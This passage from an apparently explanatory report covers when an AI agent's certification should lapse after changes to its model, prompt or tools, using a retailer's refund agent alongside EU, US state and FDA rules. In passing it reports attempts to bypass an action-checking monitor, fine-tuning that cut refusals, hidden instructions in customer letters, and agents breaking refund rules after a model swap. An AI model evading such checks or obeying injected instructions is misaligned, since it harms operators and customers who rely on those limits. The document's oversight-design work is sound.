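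Qin and colleagues use behavioral probes only as a "drift tripwire". In their 24-question test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both answered every question correctly, so the test would not have revealed a swap between them. To enforce the contract, they propose software that checks what each action would do. In a small testbed, a version of this software stopped all 32 attempts to bypass it, while a check of action names alone let 75 percent through. But the software needs a reliable way to determine an action's effects, which doesn't yet exist for unrestricted actions. Nobody has demonstrated the full scheme on one robot from deployment through repeated updates.

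The contract also barely covers how well an agent uses its powers. The retailer's agent could fall from 95 to 83 percent without exceeding its refund limit, so its identifier would stay the same. An operator also can't sign for a change it doesn't know about, such as a provider replacing the model behind a name, which *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls "product drift". The retailer would still need probes to notice the replacement and the frozen baseline to judge it.

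People who have to sign too often start to approve requests without reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest lighter approval for routine changes within agreed limits. The retailer could let its engineers replace the rolling baseline after a successful re-test and require a manager's signature only to replace the frozen one, perhaps once or twice a year.

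## When a certification lapses under laws and company policies

The retailer sets its own rules for replacing a baseline, but for some AI systems a law or a developer's published policy also determines when an old assessment is no longer valid. These rules differ in which changes trigger a new assessment, how often someone has to review a system that hasn't changed, and who does the work. None of the rules discussed here requires anyone to re-test a refund agent, but the retailer can borrow from them for its own policy.

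### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must check the system against those requirements in a conformity assessment. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user keeps using the modified system.

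Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system should be assessed again after any change that may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system, or any change of purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies these rules to a retailer whose hiring software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs:

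| Change to the hiring software | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It also assesses current staff for promotion, using performance reviews, and gains a feature that analyzes candidates' videos | Likely, unless the first assessment anticipated it |
| It ranks applicants for every job the company advertises | Unclear |
| The company retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, though results may shift between demographic groups |
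| The company changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, though the risk may change without any new code |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

The last row resembles the change to the refund agent in March. Kang and colleagues found that such a swap can change how often an agent breaks rules, but whether the certification legally lapses depends partly on what the vendor wrote down before the first sale. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broader first assessment means fewer new ones later. A broad description is useful for safety only if it comes with tests that each later change must pass.

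These are one academic's interpretations, published in a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification.

The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

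Systems already on the market by those dates, and further copies of them, stay exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a vendor that replaced an old hiring model with a safer one in 2028 might then have to meet all the requirements.

Most providers will assess their own systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale, under a plan they write themselves. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan. The Act doesn't set a fixed interval for repeating the tests.

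### Changes made further down the chain

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which many companies adapt for their own uses. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

The retailer's fine-tuning in April would be far below that threshold. Suppose the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the retailer's 8,000 transcripts average 1,000 tokens each. Three passes through them come to 24 million tokens. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the retailer would need about 200,000 times as much training to reach a third of the original:

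(15 trillion / 3) / 24 million ≈ 208,000

The computing-power threshold determines who has the legal duties of a model provider. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of whether behavior has changed, since Seth and colleagues saw refusals fall sharply after fine-tuning on only 8,000 examples.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, has a provision closer to a lapsing certification. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when something, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines the case for its safety. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

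A company can take on the duties for a high-risk system without changing the model. If the retailer built a hiring tool on a general chat system, it would become the provider of a high-risk system because of the new purpose. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, or risk a fine. The retailer could use this information to fill in some of the "not disclosed" entries in a configuration record. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

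These rules are harder to apply to general-purpose agents. CERRE describes a chat system that gains tools and planning abilities and then contributes to a high-risk purpose that no operator chose. Such a system usually has no conformity assessment to compare the change with, so it is unclear what would count as a "substantial" modification.

The developer of a downloadable model may never learn that someone has changed it. Chae and colleagues point out that these developers often can't monitor or fix what others do with the weights. Of the 500 models they examined, only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, and 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licenses, which generally don't restrict use. An operator that downloads a certified model therefore has to decide for itself when its changes have made the certification lapse.

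### Frontier models in three US states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages starting the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the other two, which together create a de facto national standard.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

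Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law doesn't define "substantial modification." Large developers decide for themselves, because the law requires their published safety frameworks to explain how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. These provisions don't appear to stop a developer from raising its own threshold for a new report, as long as it explains why.

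From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. Under the bill, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor examines compliance and internal controls and doesn't have to re-test the model. A developer whose framework treats new serving software as a minor change could pass the audit without checking whether the software changed the model's behavior.

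By default, the bill requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. This is the shortest regular interval in the bill.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A change that doubled the retailer's forbidden refunds could leave all of these risk assessments unchanged.

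### Triggers in company frameworks

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

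These triggers were suited to detecting a gradual rise in dangerous capabilities during development, but they would not have detected a missing system prompt or a faulty server. OpenAI's 2025 framework came closer to covering the retailer's problem because its triggers included significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as major new features, if earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

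Companies revise these frameworks often, so a certification that relies on one should name the version and date. The retailer could also ask its provider for contract terms such as 30 days' notice before replacing a model and same-day notice of a new filter.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests they must pass and the risks they could create. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

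CERRE gives the example of a hospital system that predicts which patients are likely to have complications after surgery. A plan for recalibrating it might work as follows, with invented test requirements:

1. The manufacturer limits the plan to recalibration on newer records of the same kind. Adding a new type of data or a new medical use would require a separate application.
2. It sets the test in advance. The new version must identify at least 90 percent of serious complications among 2,000 recent patients whose records it has never seen. In each age group, the rate can be at most 2 points below that of the version the FDA first approved.
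3. It lists possible harms, such as better predictions for elderly patients at the expense of younger ones, and explains how the test would reveal them.
4. The FDA approves the plan.
5. A year later, the manufacturer recalibrates the system and runs the test. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells hospitals what changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

The comparison with the first approved version helps to guard against bio-creep.

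But a plan for one system may not protect connected systems. In CERRE's example, a second system monitors patients after surgery and uses the first system's risk scores to set its alarms, with a stricter threshold for high-risk patients and a looser one for low-risk patients. If the recalibration moves some elderly patients into the low-risk group, their alarms will sound later, even though nobody has changed the second system. The update could therefore make the hospital less safe even if it passes every test in its plan.

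The retailer's agent depends on the order lookup in a similar way, so a change plan for the lookup should include a short test of the whole agent.

### Monitoring after approval

An AI device can also get worse without an update, for example when a hospital begins to treat different patients. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse results for particular groups.

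*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has begun to address this gap by hiring ECRI, a patient safety organization, to build a national monitoring system. ECRI will analyze 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results in dashboards and reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so the system can't yet show whether any of the more than 1,600 authorized AI devices has deteriorated. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than enforcing rules.

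ETSI (2026), a European standards organization, has published a specification for continuous conformity assessment called CABCA. The specification turns legal requirements into measurements that software can check, so that a provider or auditor can collect evidence continuously and detect violations in real time. In its announcement, ETSI says that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient, but reports no results from using the scheme.

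CABCA would suit a rule such as "no refund above $50", which software can check on every payment. It would be less useful for detecting forged courier letters until someone recognized the trick and defined a way to measure it. CABCA is also meant to support the AI Act's monitoring duty, but Article 43 still requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

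| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Regular review | Who does it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Monitoring under the provider's own plan | Provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A change that undermines the last safety report | Usually every six months for the most capable models | Developers that signed | Voluntary |
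| California and New York | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the safety framework | Developer | California yes, New York from January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Developer and independent auditor | In stages from January 2027 |
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the approved plan | No universal monitoring requirement | Manufacturer, with FDA review | Yes |

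### Should every change require a full re-test?

The simplest policy would be to repeat the full certification after every change. Some evidence supports this, since harmless training data, a productivity instruction or a new critic can change an agent's behavior in ways that are hard to predict. A rule without exceptions would also stop companies from deciding that their own changes are too small to test.

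Manufacturers object to the cost of broad requirements. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed told the FDA that duplicating existing rules for AI devices "risks undermining both patient safety and innovation". AdvaMed represents the companies that would pay for the monitoring, but the objection has merit regardless of who makes it, because money spent re-testing harmless changes can't be spent finding dangerous ones.

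Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, accepts part of this argument. Coleman warns against delaying lifesaving devices and against adding costs where variation in a device's output does no harm, but also against failing to deal with devices that keep updating themselves. The Paragon Health Institute, which published the work, recommends periodic revalidation, with additional monitoring for devices whose programming makes their output unpredictable. Hospitals could revalidate a device without seeing its code or sharing patient data with the manufacturer. The retailer's agent would need both revalidation and monitoring, because its replies vary from run to run.

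For the retailer, the larger problem with re-testing everything is false failures. Suppose it makes 100 small changes a year. Two of them raise the rate of forbidden refunds to 2 percent, and the rest leave it at 0.75 percent. An unchanged agent fails the 400-conversation test about 18 percent of the time, and an agent with the higher rate fails it about 90 percent of the time:

false failures = 98 × 0.18 ≈ 17.6

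real failures = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

The tests would cost $50,000 a year at $500 each, and about nine in ten failures would be false alarms. Staff would probably learn to ignore failures, and the many routine passes could make them just as careless.

The retailer could reduce the false failures by running a second test with fresh conversations after each failure and acting only if both tests fail. That would leave about 3.2 false failures and 1.6 real ones a year, but the chance of missing a harmful change would rise from 10 to 19 percent. The retailer could also group several small edits into one release and test them together, then test them separately if the release fails.

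Security fixes raise a different objection, because attackers can keep using a weakness while the retailer tests the repair. NIST recommends regular updates to guardrails, and a slow approval process would work against that. Suppose hidden instructions in customers' letters are costing the retailer $1,500 a day, and a new filter would block them. A full re-test takes three days, so waiting for it costs $4,500. If the filter has a 10 percent chance of causing a fault that costs $1,000 a day, installing it first has an expected cost of:

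0.10 × $1,000 × 3 = $300

The length of the test affects the harm from both options equally, so it doesn't change which option is less harmful. The retailer should install the fix first if the daily harm from the weakness exceeds the chance of a new fault multiplied by that fault's daily harm. Comparing averages is reasonable for refunds under a daily cap, but not where a new fault could do something irreversible.

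These objections are good reasons to run a smaller test for minor changes and to delay the test for urgent fixes, but not to skip the full certification after fine-tuning, a change of model or the addition of a tool. Those changes produced some of the largest effects in the earlier experiments.

### A decision table for the retailer

The retailer can write its triggers into the certificate in January, before anyone has a reason to call a particular change minor. The table uses three statuses:

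- **Valid:** the agent keeps its normal powers.
- **Suspended:** staff approve refunds while the tests run, including small ones if a full re-test is needed.
- **Lapsed:** the agent can answer questions but can't issue refunds until it passes a new certification.

The owner arranges the tests, and a manager who didn't make the change approves the result. For a planned change, the certified version stays in service while the tester examines the new one.

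| Change | Owner | Tests to repeat | Certification meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wording edit covered by an approved change plan | Prompt engineer | 50 difficult conversations | Valid |
| Any other change to the prompt, memory or scaffold | Engineering lead | Full certification through the new version | Valid for the old version |
| Fine-tuning, a new model version or a different model | Engineering lead | Full certification, plus the extra tests for that weight change | Valid for the old version; lapsed if the provider retires it before the new one passes |
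| New tool or higher refund limit | Product manager | Full certification, plus requests that the agent can now carry out | Valid with the tool off or the old limit in place |
| Unexpected change in a tool's responses | Engineer responsible for the tool | Tool probes, then 50 difficult conversations that use the tool | Suspended |
| Fingerprint alarm | Engineer on duty | Repeated probes, then 50 difficult conversations, then a full re-test if nobody can explain the alarm | Valid after the first alarm; suspended if it repeats |
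| Urgent security fix | Security lead | 50 difficult conversations at once and a full re-test within a week | Suspended |
| New customer tactic, such as forged letters | Fraud team | New test conversations and an audit of recent refunds | Suspended for requests that fit the tactic |
| Large rise in refund requests | Finance manager | None if the old results meet a recalculated limit; otherwise a larger full re-test | Valid if they meet it; otherwise suspended |
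| Four weeks since the last full re-test | Certification manager | Full re-test | Valid; suspended if the test is late |
| Failed full re-test | Certification manager | Full certification after a repair or rollback | Lapsed |
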